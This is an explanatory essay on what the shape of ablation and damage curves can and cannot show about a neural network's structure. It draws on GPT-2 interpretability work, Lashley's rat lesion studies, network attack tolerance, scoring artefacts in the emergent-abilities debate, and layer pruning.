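# What the Shape of an Ablation Effect Shows About a Mechanism

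## Ablation, damage curves and the question of structure

Ablation means removing or replacing the output of one part of a neural network to see what changes. Neuroscientists have long studied brain damage, which they call lesions, in much the same way. A researcher who removes more and more of a network, or trains one with a part missing, can plot how its performance changes and use the curve to infer how the network is built. A sudden collapse suggests a chain of parts that fails when one is removed, while a slow decline suggests that many parts share the work. Whether either conclusion follows depends on what else could have produced the same curve, a problem that arises even with a single ablation.

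GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how. Three of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that carry information from one word to another, pick out "Mary" and copy it towards the output. The paper calls these three name mover heads, and no other heads pushed the answer towards "Mary" as strongly. Yet removing all three at once reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 5%. When *MURANO* (Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) repeated the removal with new software, the preference rose by about 1%.

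A small drop after the heads are removed is compatible with three explanations. The heads may look as if they copy the name when nothing depends on them. They may have duplicates that were doing the same job all along. Or other parts of the model may have changed their output after the removal and made up the loss. Small drops are also common. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review studies of head ablation and conclude that most heads can be removed without catastrophic loss.

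### What a transformer computes

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its position. It then passes through 12 layers, each containing two kinds of component. An attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then brings a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current position. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) applies a nonlinear transformation to the vector at each position separately.

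Neither kind of component overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so the vector is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out in full, and for a 12-layer model it comes to:

final stream = embedding + (heads₁ + MLP₁) + (heads₂ + MLP₂) + … + (heads₁₂ + MLP₁₂)

Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that a component can influence any later one, even one many layers on, because earlier contributions stay in the sum. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a particular behaviour.

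At the end, the model rescales the final stream and converts it into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the gap between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The other common measure is loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss.

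### Three ways to ablate

To ablate a component, a researcher runs the model but replaces the component's output with another value, then lets everything after it compute normally. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of texts. Resample ablation uses its output on a different, randomly chosen text.

Zero is an arbitrary value to substitute for a component's output. Suppose the output normally lies between 8 and 12. Later components were trained with a value near 10 always present, so a zero gives them an input that no text would produce. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and suspected this cause. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing a component unrelated to the task may still disrupt later components that do matter.

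Mean ablation keeps the part of a component's output that is constant across the reference set and removes the part that varies, so what it removes depends on the choice of set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Their averaged heads could still signal that a name belonged in the gap, but not which name. However, the average can be a value the component never produces. For example, a component that outputs only +1 and −1, equally often, has a mean of 0.

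In resample ablation, every replacement is a real output, but it comes from a different text and may not fit the rest of the stream. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a short geometric proof that combining parts of natural states can produce an unnatural one. If a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a point r√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc.

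*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement value can do harm. It can delete information the model was using, or it can spoof, which means inserting information that is misleading or that contradicts what the other components supply. To minimize spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant that raises the loss least. No constant carries any information about the text, so any loss beyond that under zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing. For the median component on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the best constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. By these figures, nearly nine-tenths of a typical zero-ablation effect came from the zeros rather than from the missing information. Spoofing of this kind exaggerates damage, so it does not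 obviously explain a drop of only 5%.

### Direct and total effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrow a distinction from the theory of causation that helps with the name movers. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when later components are free to respond. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its value from the intact run.

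Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit gap and a later head adds 1. When a researcher ablates the first head, the later head adds 2.5 instead. The direct effect is a loss of 2, but the total effect is a loss of only 0.5 because the later head makes up 1.5. To measure the direct effect alone, a researcher can change a component's contribution to the final logits without changing the residual stream that later layers receive. Ablation changes the stream itself. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this also removes the component's influence on all later layers.

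The 5% in the puzzle is a total effect. Wang and colleagues had also measured something close to the direct effect (they let influence pass through MLPs but not through other heads), and for the name movers it was large. That makes it very hard to argue that these heads were irrelevant. It also rules out the simplest form of duplication. The logits depend on a sum, so even if other heads had been adding the same thing all along, removing three contributions would still have lowered the total. For the gap to stay where it was, something downstream had to change, either the output of other components or the final rescaling. Wang and colleagues found later heads that took over the copying after the removal, a case of what is now called self-repair. A duplicate that was already active can hide an ablation completely only if one copy of the signal is enough for some later component and extra copies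 don't change that component's output.

McGrath and colleagues accordingly warn against treating a weak ablation effect as a sign that a component is unimportant.

### Two kinds of curve

A single ablation gives one data point, which can fit very different mechanisms. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue this about components that seem to respond when an earlier one is removed. Deleting the earlier component cannot show whether the later one switches on only once the signal has gone or responds in proportion to every reduction. Reducing the signal in steps should produce a flat stretch followed by a rise if the component switches on, and a straight line if its response is proportional. Within the signal's normal range, the straight line was a good fit in the four models they tested.

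A damage curve plots performance against the amount of damage. The amount can be the number of parts removed. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), for instance, ranks a model's heads by their sensitivity to content, ablates the top one, then the top two, and so on up to half of all heads, and compares each step with removing the same number of random heads. A control like this is essential because removing any part reduces a network's capacity somewhat. Li and Subramani match their random sets in both size and the mix of heads and MLPs. The amount can also be how strongly a part is damaged. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) includes tests that halve a component's output instead of deleting it.

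A learning curve plots performance or loss against training time, here for a network that someone has damaged before or during training. A damage curve tests what a finished network depends on, whereas a learning curve tests whether training can compensate for the missing part, because the weights can still change. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports closely related experiments. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what followed it. The researchers clamped a head's attention pattern, fixing it from outside throughout training, and tracked how the loss fell. The clamp supplied a working part rather than removing one, but the logic of the comparison is the same.

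Four shapes matter most, two for each kind of curve:

- Gradual loss: performance declines over a wide range of damage, with no single step responsible for most of the fall.
- Sudden loss: most of the fall happens within a narrow range of damage, whether that range comes at the first removal or the last.
- Slower learning: the damaged network reaches the same level as an intact one, but later.
- Permanent plateau: the damaged network stops improving below the intact level and stays there however long training continues.

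No experiment observes "however long". A plateau at the end of a run may be slow learning that the researchers stopped too early.

### Serial, redundant and additive structure

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines logic gates that closely correspond to the structures people hope to infer from these shapes. Take three components, A, B and C.

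In a serial structure, every stage is needed. Suppose A detects that "John" occurs twice, B uses that signal to steer attention away from "John", and C copies the remaining name. These are roughly the steps that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. If any one of the three is removed, the answer fails. Chen and colleagues' AND gate, which needs several inputs to be present at once, also fails if any one of them is removed. Ablating whole components can therefore show that the function needs A, B and C, but not whether they act one after another or side by side.

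In a redundant structure (Chen and colleagues' OR gate), any one component is enough for the function to work. Suppose A, B and C each send the name "Mary" to a later component that needs to receive it only once. Removing one or two of them changes nothing, and the function stops only when all three are removed.

In an additive structure, their ADDER gate, the components' contributions are summed. If A adds 1.5 to the logit gap, B adds 1.2 and C adds 0.8, the total is 3.5, and removing B leaves 2.3. Removing a component always lowers the gap by exactly the amount it added, regardless of the order of removal.

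Real circuits mix serial and redundant structure. Wang and colleagues give the example of two identical serial circuits that run in parallel, where either one is enough. The behaviour disappears only if a link is broken in each circuit. Other cases fall between the two types. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) raises the possibility of an MLP mechanism that relies on two heads but works reasonably well with one.

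### The inference from shape to structure

An argument from the shape of a curve to the structure of a network needs three premises:

1. The proposed structure predicts the shape, given which components the researchers ablated, in what order, and how they measured performance.
2. Rival structures do not predict that shape, or make it much less likely.
3. The experiment recorded the shape without distortion, so that neither the replacement value nor the performance measure created it.

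The first premise is usually the easiest to satisfy, but it is weak evidence on its own, because redundancy and irrelevance both predict that removing one component will do little harm. An observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under them. If a small drop is 90% likely under both redundancy and irrelevance, the ratio is one, and seeing the drop leaves the odds unchanged. For the name movers, the evidence that shifted the odds was their large direct effect, which an irrelevant head would not have had.

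The second premise also depends on which rival explanations researchers have thought of. A researcher in 2022 who considered only the explanations "irrelevant" and "duplicated" would have taken the large direct effect as proof of duplication and missed compensation.

When the third premise fails, the result can be mistaken for a finding. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compared attention heads it had linked to reasoning with a set of heads from the base model. Mean-ablating either set lowered the benchmark score from about 60 to about 50, which would suggest that the two sets matter equally. The researchers judged that mean ablation often failed to separate groups of heads, so they used zero ablation instead. They treat a large drop under zero ablation only as evidence that the model depends on those heads when their output is removed entirely, because the zeros themselves may cause some of the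 drop.

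## The curves that different structures predict

For simple structures, a short calculation gives the damage curve. Suppose a function depends on n components, and damage removes each one independently with probability s. Each component is either intact or gone, and nothing compensates for a loss. Then s measures the damage, and performance is the probability that the function still works or, for an additive structure, the share of the signal that remains.

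A serial structure works only if every component survives. Each survives with probability 1 − s, so all n survive with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. A redundant structure fails only if every component fails, which has probability sⁿ, so it works with probability 1 − sⁿ. Many systems lie between these extremes and need some minimum number k of their n components. To find the probability that such a k-out-of-n structure works, add up the chances of exactly k survivors, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n:

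P(works) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − s)ʲ sⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j components out of n. Setting k = n gives the serial formula, and setting k = 1 gives the redundant one.

In an additive structure, each component's share of the signal disappears with probability s, so the expected signal is 1 − s times the original, however many components there are and however unequal their shares. The curve is therefore a straight line, with no point at which the structure switches from working to failing.

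With five components, the formulas give these values:

| Structure | Formula | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | (1 − s)⁵ | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| Redundant | 1 − s⁵ | 0.9997 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Three out of five | binomial sum, k = 3 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Additive | 1 − s | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The serial structure loses most at the start, and half of such systems have failed by s = 0.13. The redundant structure reaches the same point only at s = 0.87, after a long flat stretch, or shoulder, in which damage accumulates but performance hardly changes. A sudden collapse is therefore not enough to identify a chain, because a chain starts to fail with the first damage. If the collapse comes after a shoulder, a more natural explanation is that the network had spare parts and damage has disabled them.

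The three-out-of-five structure also has a shoulder, but a shorter one, and the fall gets steeper as the number of parts grows. A function that needs any 60 of 100 components works about 99% of the time with 30% damage and about 3% of the time with 50% damage. Of the four structures in the table, only the additive one declines at a constant rate.

### Averages and single runs

The values in the table are averages over many random lesions. A single network behaves differently as it loses its five components one at a time. The additive system loses some performance with each removal, but each of the others drops from full performance to nothing at a single removal: the serial system at the first, the three-out-of-five system at the third, and the redundant system at the fifth.

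The serial curve is smooth because some random lesions hit the chain and others miss it. This smoothing is strong when a small circuit sits inside a large network. In a model with 144 attention heads, for example, a chain of three survives the random removal of 14 heads in 73% of cases and the removal of 50 in 28%. A plot of the average would show a gradual decline, even though no single model performed at half strength.

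The spread of individual results can therefore distinguish structures that have the same average. At s = 0.5, the additive and three-out-of-five structures both average 0.50, so reporting only the mean hides the difference between them. With five equal shares, 20 of the 32 possible lesions leave the additive system at 0.4 or 0.6, while the three-out-of-five system is at 0 or 1 after every lesion.

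### Different structures, same curve

Even a perfectly measured average can't distinguish some structures. A function that depends entirely on one component survives with probability 1 − s, so its average declines along the same straight line as that of a function with a hundred equal, additive contributors.

A mixed test can produce the same line even when no component supplies part of a summed signal. Suppose half the questions need both of two components, and the other half can be answered with either one. The expected score is ½(1 − s)² + ½(1 − s²), which simplifies to 1 − s.

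Other pairs of structures predict different curves that would be hard to tell apart in an experiment. Wang and colleagues' example of two identical chains in parallel, with two links in each, gives 0.87, 0.44 and 0.08 at the three damage levels in the table, while a two-out-of-three structure gives 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10. The curves differ by s²(1 − s)², which never exceeds 0.0625. Even at the damage level where the gap is widest, an experimenter would need about 250 random lesions to make it twice the standard error.

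### Lashley's rats

In the 1920s, the American psychologist Karl Lashley removed different amounts of cortex, the outer layer of the brain, from rats and counted their errors in mazes. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* describes his 1929 graph, which plots errors in mazes of three levels of difficulty against six degrees of damage. In the hardest maze, which had eight blind alleys, the correlation between lesion size and learning errors was 0.86. The location of the damage seemed to matter little.

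Gruevska (2022), in *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology*, recounts that Lashley found no clear support for the view that particular regions hold particular abilities. Lashley concluded that the total mass of tissue mattered rather than the region, which he called mass action. His companion term, equipotentiality, means that one part of an area can do the work of another.

The 1929 data left the shape of the curve uncertain, and some early results hinted at a jump once 15 to 20% of the cortex had gone. To settle the matter, Lashley and Wiley, in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, trained 127 rats with lesions and 60 intact ones. On the one maze in which they trained nearly all the rats, which had eight blind alleys, intact animals averaged 33 errors. Animals that had lost less than 10% of the cortex averaged 53, and the averages for the next three bands of 10% were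 143, 293 and 449. There was no jump. The best-fitting curve of the form they chose was

E = 38.39 × e^(0.0698 L)

where E is the number of errors and L the percentage of cortex destroyed. By this formula, errors double with every further 10% of cortex lost.

The curve has no shoulder, which rules out the strongest version of equipotentiality. If any part of the cortex were enough for learning the maze, small lesions would not have raised errors, yet they raised them by more than half. Mass action, in the sense of many parts that each contribute something, is still possible. More surprisingly, a chain is also possible. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had analysed the 1929 data for the hardest maze and found that learning efficiency varied with the sixth power of the cortex left intact, which is the serial formula with n = 6. The later curve gives a similar number. For small s, (1 − s)ⁿ is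 close to e^(−ns), so if efficiency is the inverse of errors, Lashley and Wiley's exponent corresponds to an n of about 7.

The data that Lashley read as evidence of mass action also fit the formula for a chain of separate parts. This fit does not show that maze learning has six or seven stages, because learning efficiency is not a probability of survival, a surgeon does not remove parts independently, and Lashley and Wiley attached no significance to the exact form of their curve.

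The evidence contradicts one version of the chain, in which each blind alley in a maze depends on its own piece of cortex and a rat needs all the pieces. Lashley and Wiley built mazes with 4, 8, 12 and 16 blind alleys on a single plan. With a quarter of the cortex gone, the serial formula gives 0.75⁴, or 0.32, for the shortest maze and 0.75¹⁶, or 0.01, for the longest, so the damage should have made the longest maze about 30 times harder relative to the shortest. But intact rats made 5.5 times as many errors in the longest maze as in the shortest, and damaged rats made 5.6 times as many. Any chain must therefore consist of abilities that all the mazes use.

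### Hunter's reply

Walter Hunter, another American psychologist, offered an explanation based on such abilities. A rat finds its way by sight, touch, the feel of its own movements and other senses, and each of these has its own area of cortex. A larger lesion damages more of these areas and leaves the rat with fewer senses to use, so errors rise with lesion size even if every sense has a fixed location. If the senses are about equally useful, the location of a lesion will make little difference to the number of errors.

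The argument had a precedent a century earlier. The French physiologist Pierre Flourens had cut away animals' brains in successive slices and concluded that the brain acts as a whole. Franz Joseph Gall, who believed in separate organs for separate faculties, objected that this procedure "mutilates all the organs at once", in a passage quoted by Serendip Studio, an educational website. If Gall was right, Flourens's results could not show that the organs were alike.

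Lashley answered that depriving a rat of a sense slowed its maze learning much less than removing the cortical field for that sense. This is a good objection to the idea that the fields matter only because they receive sensory signals. It leaves open a broader version of Hunter's account, in which each field also has some other localized function in maze learning. Lashley and Wiley considered a version of this in which different rats rely on different fields, and concluded that it was possible but had no direct support.

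Lashley and Wiley also compared rats whose lesions lay mostly in one field and averaged about 16% of the cortex. The rats averaged 154 errors after damage to the motor field, 173 after damage to the body-sensation field, 157 for vision and 92 for hearing. The first three averages are close to equal, as equipotentiality predicts. Hunter might have expected the lower figure for hearing, since sound is probably the least useful guide in a maze. With 11 to 14 rats in each group, the differences were statistically weak, and Lashley and Wiley called their evidence on exact equivalence inconclusive.

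Later work on rats' memory for a maze they had already learned gave clearer evidence that location matters. Thomas's *Reanalysis of Lashley's Retention Data* (1970) points out that in Lashley's own experiment, every rat with a lesion of 9.7 to 11% had it in the same region, towards the back of the cortex. An apparent effect of size in that range could therefore be an effect of location. Thomas and Weir tested this in *The effects of lesions in the frontal or posterior association cortex* (1975). They trained 22 rats on Lashley's hardest maze until each had run it ten times in a row without error, operated, and then retrained them. Lesions of 5 to 10% of the cortex in the parietal area, which lies within that region, increased errors. Lesions of similar size at the front tip of the brain did not. The deficits were small, and an experiment on memory does not establish how rats learn a new maze.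 But Thomas and Weir held size roughly constant and varied location, so they could separate the two effects in a way that is impossible with a plot of errors against total damage.

Individual rats also differed widely from the smooth average curve. Two of Lashley and Wiley's animals had each lost 29.4% of the cortex, but one made 38 errors on the eight-alley maze, close to the intact average, and the other made 1,192. The differences between damaged rats were mostly stable, though some could have been luck. Rats that did badly in one maze also did badly in another, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.92. Lashley and Wiley could match nearly every surprisingly good performer with a poor one whose lesion was practically identical. Each rat supplied only one point on the curve, so nobody knows what any single animal's curve would have looked like.

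The maze score may combine several abilities. The Dutch physiologist Frederik Buytendijk doubted that it could measure intelligence, and Gruevska describes how he repeated the experiments in 1931 to check. Lashley himself called the maze habit "an extremely complex thing" in notes that *The Influence of "Background Theories"* quotes. If a score depends on many abilities, it can decline smoothly even when each one is lost abruptly. Lashley and Wiley's review of earlier experiments includes tasks with no such decline, such as pattern vision, where performance did not correlate with the extent of damage to the visual cortex.

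### Identical copies and different parts

Even when a shoulder comes from spare capacity, it does not show what kind. The spare parts may be identical copies, or they may be different parts that can do the same job, which biologists call degeneracy. In *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020) give the example of lifting a cup, which a person can do with either hand and so can still do after injuring one. They reserve the word "redundancy" for inefficiency, such as using both hands when one would do. The ability to lift the cup survives the loss of either hand but not of both, so the damage curve is 1 − s², the same as for two identical copies.

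An identical copy would cover every task that the lost part performed, but a degenerate part may cover only some of them. Someone with one injured hand can still lift a cup but will struggle to tie a shoelace. Sajid and colleagues therefore treat degeneracy as dependent on context, and measure it by the uncertainty that remains about which cause produced an outcome. If the cup has moved and either hand is equally likely to have lifted it, the uncertainty is one bit. A damage curve for a single task doesn't show how the spare parts behave on other tasks.

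The two kinds of spare part may also differ in how often they fail together. The formula 1 − sⁿ holds only if the copies fail independently, but two attention heads that read from the same earlier head can lose their input at once. If a shared fault disables every copy with probability c, the function works with probability (1 − c)(1 − sⁿ). With c = 0.1, five copies at s = 0.2 give 0.90 instead of 0.9997, and more copies cannot raise this above 0.90. Parts that work in different ways may share fewer faults, though this is not guaranteed.

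### Random failure and targeted attack

All the formulas so far assume that damage is random. Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), showed how much this assumption matters. They simulated two networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, every node had roughly the same number of links. In the second, which they call scale-free, most nodes had few links and a few hubs had very many. They then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average length of the shortest path between two nodes.

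In the homogeneous network, paths grew steadily longer as nodes were removed, and the order of removal made little difference. In the scale-free network, removing 5% of the nodes at random had no effect on path length, because most of those nodes had few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. Results were similar on a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, where removing 2.5% at random had no effect but removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled the average path length.

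As more nodes were removed, the networks broke into fragments. The scale-free network shrank slowly under random removal, with no visible threshold, but under attack it fell apart once about 18% of its nodes were removed. Albert and colleagues reported a threshold of about 28% for the homogeneous network, which looks too low for random removal. By a standard result, a random network keeps one large connected cluster as long as its surviving nodes average more than one link each. If they start with an average of four, this holds until 75% of the nodes are removed. The curve has the same shape at either value, with a large cluster that breaks up at a threshold.

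Both networks had alternative routes between nodes, so redundant wiring alone does not produce tolerance of random failure. The scale-free network declined slowly or collapsed depending only on how the experimenters chose which nodes to remove. Ablating attention heads in order of importance is an attack in this sense, so the resulting curve is not comparable with the random-lesion formulas.

Removing the least important parts first, by contrast, can create a shoulder. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) removed the connections of small image classifiers in 5,000 steps, always taking those with the smallest weights and retraining the network after each step. In a four-layer network that recognized handwritten digits with 97% accuracy, performance stayed nearly flat until about 1% of the connections remained, and then collapsed. The order of removal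 spared the strongest connections, and retraining let the remaining ones compensate for those removed. Without retraining, performance degraded rapidly. The shoulder therefore shows that a very sparse network can do the task after it has adapted, but not that 99% of the original connections were redundant or that the original network could lose a random 90% of them and still work.

### What a single curve can exclude

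The initial slope of a random-damage curve equals the sum of the losses from removing each component alone. When s is small, two components rarely fail together, so the expected loss is about s times that sum. For five components in series, removing any one eliminates the whole signal, so the slope is 5. For five redundant components, removing any one causes no loss, so the slope is 0. For an additive structure, the individual losses add up to the whole signal, so the slope is 1, the same as for a single indispensable component.

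If performance stays flat at first, none of the components ablated so far was indispensable on its own, provided that nothing compensated for the loss. To tell redundant components from irrelevant ones, a researcher has to continue until performance falls, or ablate components together. An initial slope steeper than 1 rules out a purely additive structure, and one clearly above zero rules out full redundancy. In a single unaveraged run, a partial loss rules out all-or-nothing structures, but only if the score comes from one function rather than from many test questions that fail at different points.

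A curve's shape rules out a structure only for the measure on the vertical axis. Lashley and Wiley's curve for efficiency, the inverse of errors, starts with a slope of about 7, which is too steep for parts that each add a share of efficiency. The logarithm of errors in the same data rises in a straight line, as it would if removing each piece of cortex added a fixed amount to it.

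## How measurement changes the shape

A scoring rule can produce a cliff in the results even when the network degrades gradually. Suppose a model answers in ten tokens, and as damage increases, the probability that each token is right falls from 0.98 to 0.9 and then to 0.8. The average number of wrong tokens per answer rises steadily, from 0.2 to 1 to 2. But if the test gives credit only when all ten tokens match, and errors are independent, the expected score is the per-token probability raised to the tenth power, which falls from 0.82 to 0.35 to 0.11.

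When a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is correct, the score follows the serial formula, with tokens in place of components. The curve therefore resembles that of a ten-part chain even if the network contains no chain. Testing shorter answers helps separate the two cases. If each token has a 0.8 chance of being correct, a two-token answer still scores 0.64, whereas a chain of components inside the network would be just as fragile with short answers.

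Multiple-choice tests create cliffs in another way. A model answers correctly if its margin, the logit of the correct option minus the highest logit among the other options, is positive. Suppose the margin on one question falls linearly as more of the network is removed, from 2 when the network is intact to −2 when everything is gone. The model answers correctly until half the network is gone and wrongly from then on, even though the margin falls at the same rate throughout.

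*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the general case, in which a test measures the probability that a hidden score exceeds a threshold. How steeply that probability falls depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If margins are normally distributed around the same straight line with a standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy is 98% with a quarter of the network removed, 50% with half removed and 2% with three-quarters removed. With a standard deviation of 2, accuracy is 69%, 50% and 31%. A steep fall in accuracy may therefore mean only that the test questions were about equally hard.

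### The dispute over emergent abilities

In the early 2020s, researchers reported that language models suddenly acquired some abilities, which they called emergent, as the models grew larger. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring had created most of the jumps. They gave arithmetic problems to four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On problems with four- or five-digit answers, exact-match accuracy seemed to leap at the largest sizes. When they scored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size.

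Small tests contributed to the effect. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually score zero on a test of a hundred. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

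Later work has shown that some jumps remain even with continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams throughout training. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer, and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) all improved only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level, although the last two measures are continuous. Scoring does not easily explain this, because when a model is guessing, any increase in the logit of the right answer raises its probability at once. A flat stretch in probability therefore suggests that the logits were hardly improving either.

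*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists further tasks that still show jumps, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation. It also criticizes the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence, because four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, too low to count despite the jump from 20% to 90%. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found several continuous measures that changed abruptly at the same point, which is hard to attribute to the choice of any one measure. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in accuracy is weak evidence of a jump inside the model, but they did not rule out internal jumps.

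### What survives a change of scale

The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made a more general version of this argument about memory experiments. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another. In Loftus's invented example, people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds, and recall drops more between those times in condition 2 than in condition 1. This doesn't establish that people forget faster in condition 2, because recall is only an indirect measure of the information in memory. Loftus drew four possible curves relating the two, all rising throughout. Under two of the curves, information also declined faster in condition 2. Under the third, it declined equally fast in both conditions, and under the fourth, it declined faster in condition 1.

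The same thing can happen with two attention heads. Suppose the logit gap between two candidate names is 4, and each head contributes 2. Removing one head leaves a gap of 2, and removing both leaves 0. If these names are the only possible answers, the probability of the right one falls from 0.98 to 0.88 with one head removed and to 0.50 with both removed. Removing either head alone lowers the probability by 10 points, but removing both lowers it by 48. On the probability scale, each head appears to compensate for the loss of the other, even though their effects on the logit gap add.

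*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) calls an interaction removable if some increasing change of scale would make the effects additive. An interaction that crosses over is not removable. If ablating head A lowers performance while head B is intact but raises it once B is ablated, no increasing change of scale can turn the rise into a fall.

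If A and B are fully redundant, removing A should have no effect while B is intact and a large effect once B is gone. A difference of zero stays zero on any scale, so in theory rescaling can't remove this pattern. In practice, a researcher has to show that the first effect is exactly zero rather than small, and small effects are very hard to detect when performance is near perfect. Wagenmakers and colleagues therefore class such cases as borderline. They judged only 4 of the 66 interactions in a year's issues of *Psychology and Aging* to be clearly non-removable.

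Loftus also describes a stricter test for experiments with three levels of each factor, such as three strengths of damage to one component (a, b and c) and three to another (p, q and r). Suppose performance is higher at rb than at qc, and higher at qa than at pb. If the two components' contributions add up on some scale, performance must also be higher at ra than at pc, because adding the two inequalities cancels b and q. In one of Loftus's examples, the first two comparisons hold (0.70 against 0.65 and 0.45 against 0.35), but performance is 0.50 at ra and 0.55 at pc, so no increasing change of scale can make those effects additive.

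Rescaling the scores on a damage curve with an increasing function preserves their order. It therefore does not change which of two lesions does more harm, whether performance ever recovers as damage grows, or whether two networks' curves cross when both use the same measure. It can change whether the curve is straight, how steep it is at the start, and where it falls fastest. Comparisons between tasks raise the same problem in the form of resource artefacts. One response is state-trace analysis, which relies only on the order of scores.

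A threshold distorts the curve more than this, because it gives the same score to a margin of 3 and a margin of 0.1. Accuracy can therefore stay flat while the margin steadily declines.

### Collapse under layer pruning

Layer pruning removes whole layers from a language model to make it cheaper to run. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) measured how many layers a model can lose. For each number of layers, they removed the block of that size whose output was most similar to its input. They tested the pruned models on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. As they removed more layers, accuracy stayed nearly flat and then fell to chance, at 45 to 55% of layers removed in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models.

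Gromov and colleagues then briefly retrained the pruned models, a step they call healing. In the healed models, accuracy still collapsed, but loss on ordinary web text rose slowly and linearly through the same range. That smooth curve describes models that had partly recovered. Before healing, loss had also risen fairly sharply, to the level of random guessing, at about the same point as the accuracy collapse. The loss also covers all kinds of text, while the exam tests knowledge, so the contrast between them looks like a threshold effect but is not purely one of scale.

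Multiple-choice scoring doesn't always produce a shoulder. Llama-2-70B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, fell with any amount of pruning. Gromov and colleagues suggest that deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling facts. Alternatively, many HellaSwag questions may have had small margins from the start.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, made a closer comparison by measuring the margin and the accuracy on the same questions. They calculated the average margin at every layer by applying the model's final output step to that layer's residual stream. In intact models, the average margin was negative through the early layers and then abruptly turned positive, at layer 18 of 32 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B.

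They then pruned the models one layer at a time. The two Llama models still worked with 12.5% of their layers removed but had collapsed by 37.5%, and Qwen3-4B still worked at 11.1% but had collapsed by 30.6%. In both Llama models, the procedure first removed a layer from before the crossing at the 37.5% step. Across models and tasks, the layer of the crossing correlated at −0.96 with how much pruning a model could tolerate. This correlation covers only three models, two of which cross at almost the same depth, so much of it may reflect the difference between Qwen3-4B and the Llamas.

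Shi and colleagues conclude that collapse happens when pruning reaches the early layers and stops the margin from ever turning positive, but some of their results don't fit. Qwen3-4B still worked with four layers (11.1%) removed, including layer 2, which is far before the crossing. In Llama3-8B, removing layer 17 reduced accuracy on the ARC-Challenge science questions to 72%, compared with 83% after removing layer 19. But on three of the seven tests, removing layer 17 did no more harm than removing layer 19.

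The reported abrupt change occurs with depth in a single model, not with the amount of damage. Pruning more layers from Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B kept lowering the margin at the final layer until it fell below zero, where it stayed. Scoring with a threshold at zero makes that decline look like a collapse. The crossing at layer 18 may be a real feature of the network, but the sudden drop in the damage curve could still come largely from the scoring.

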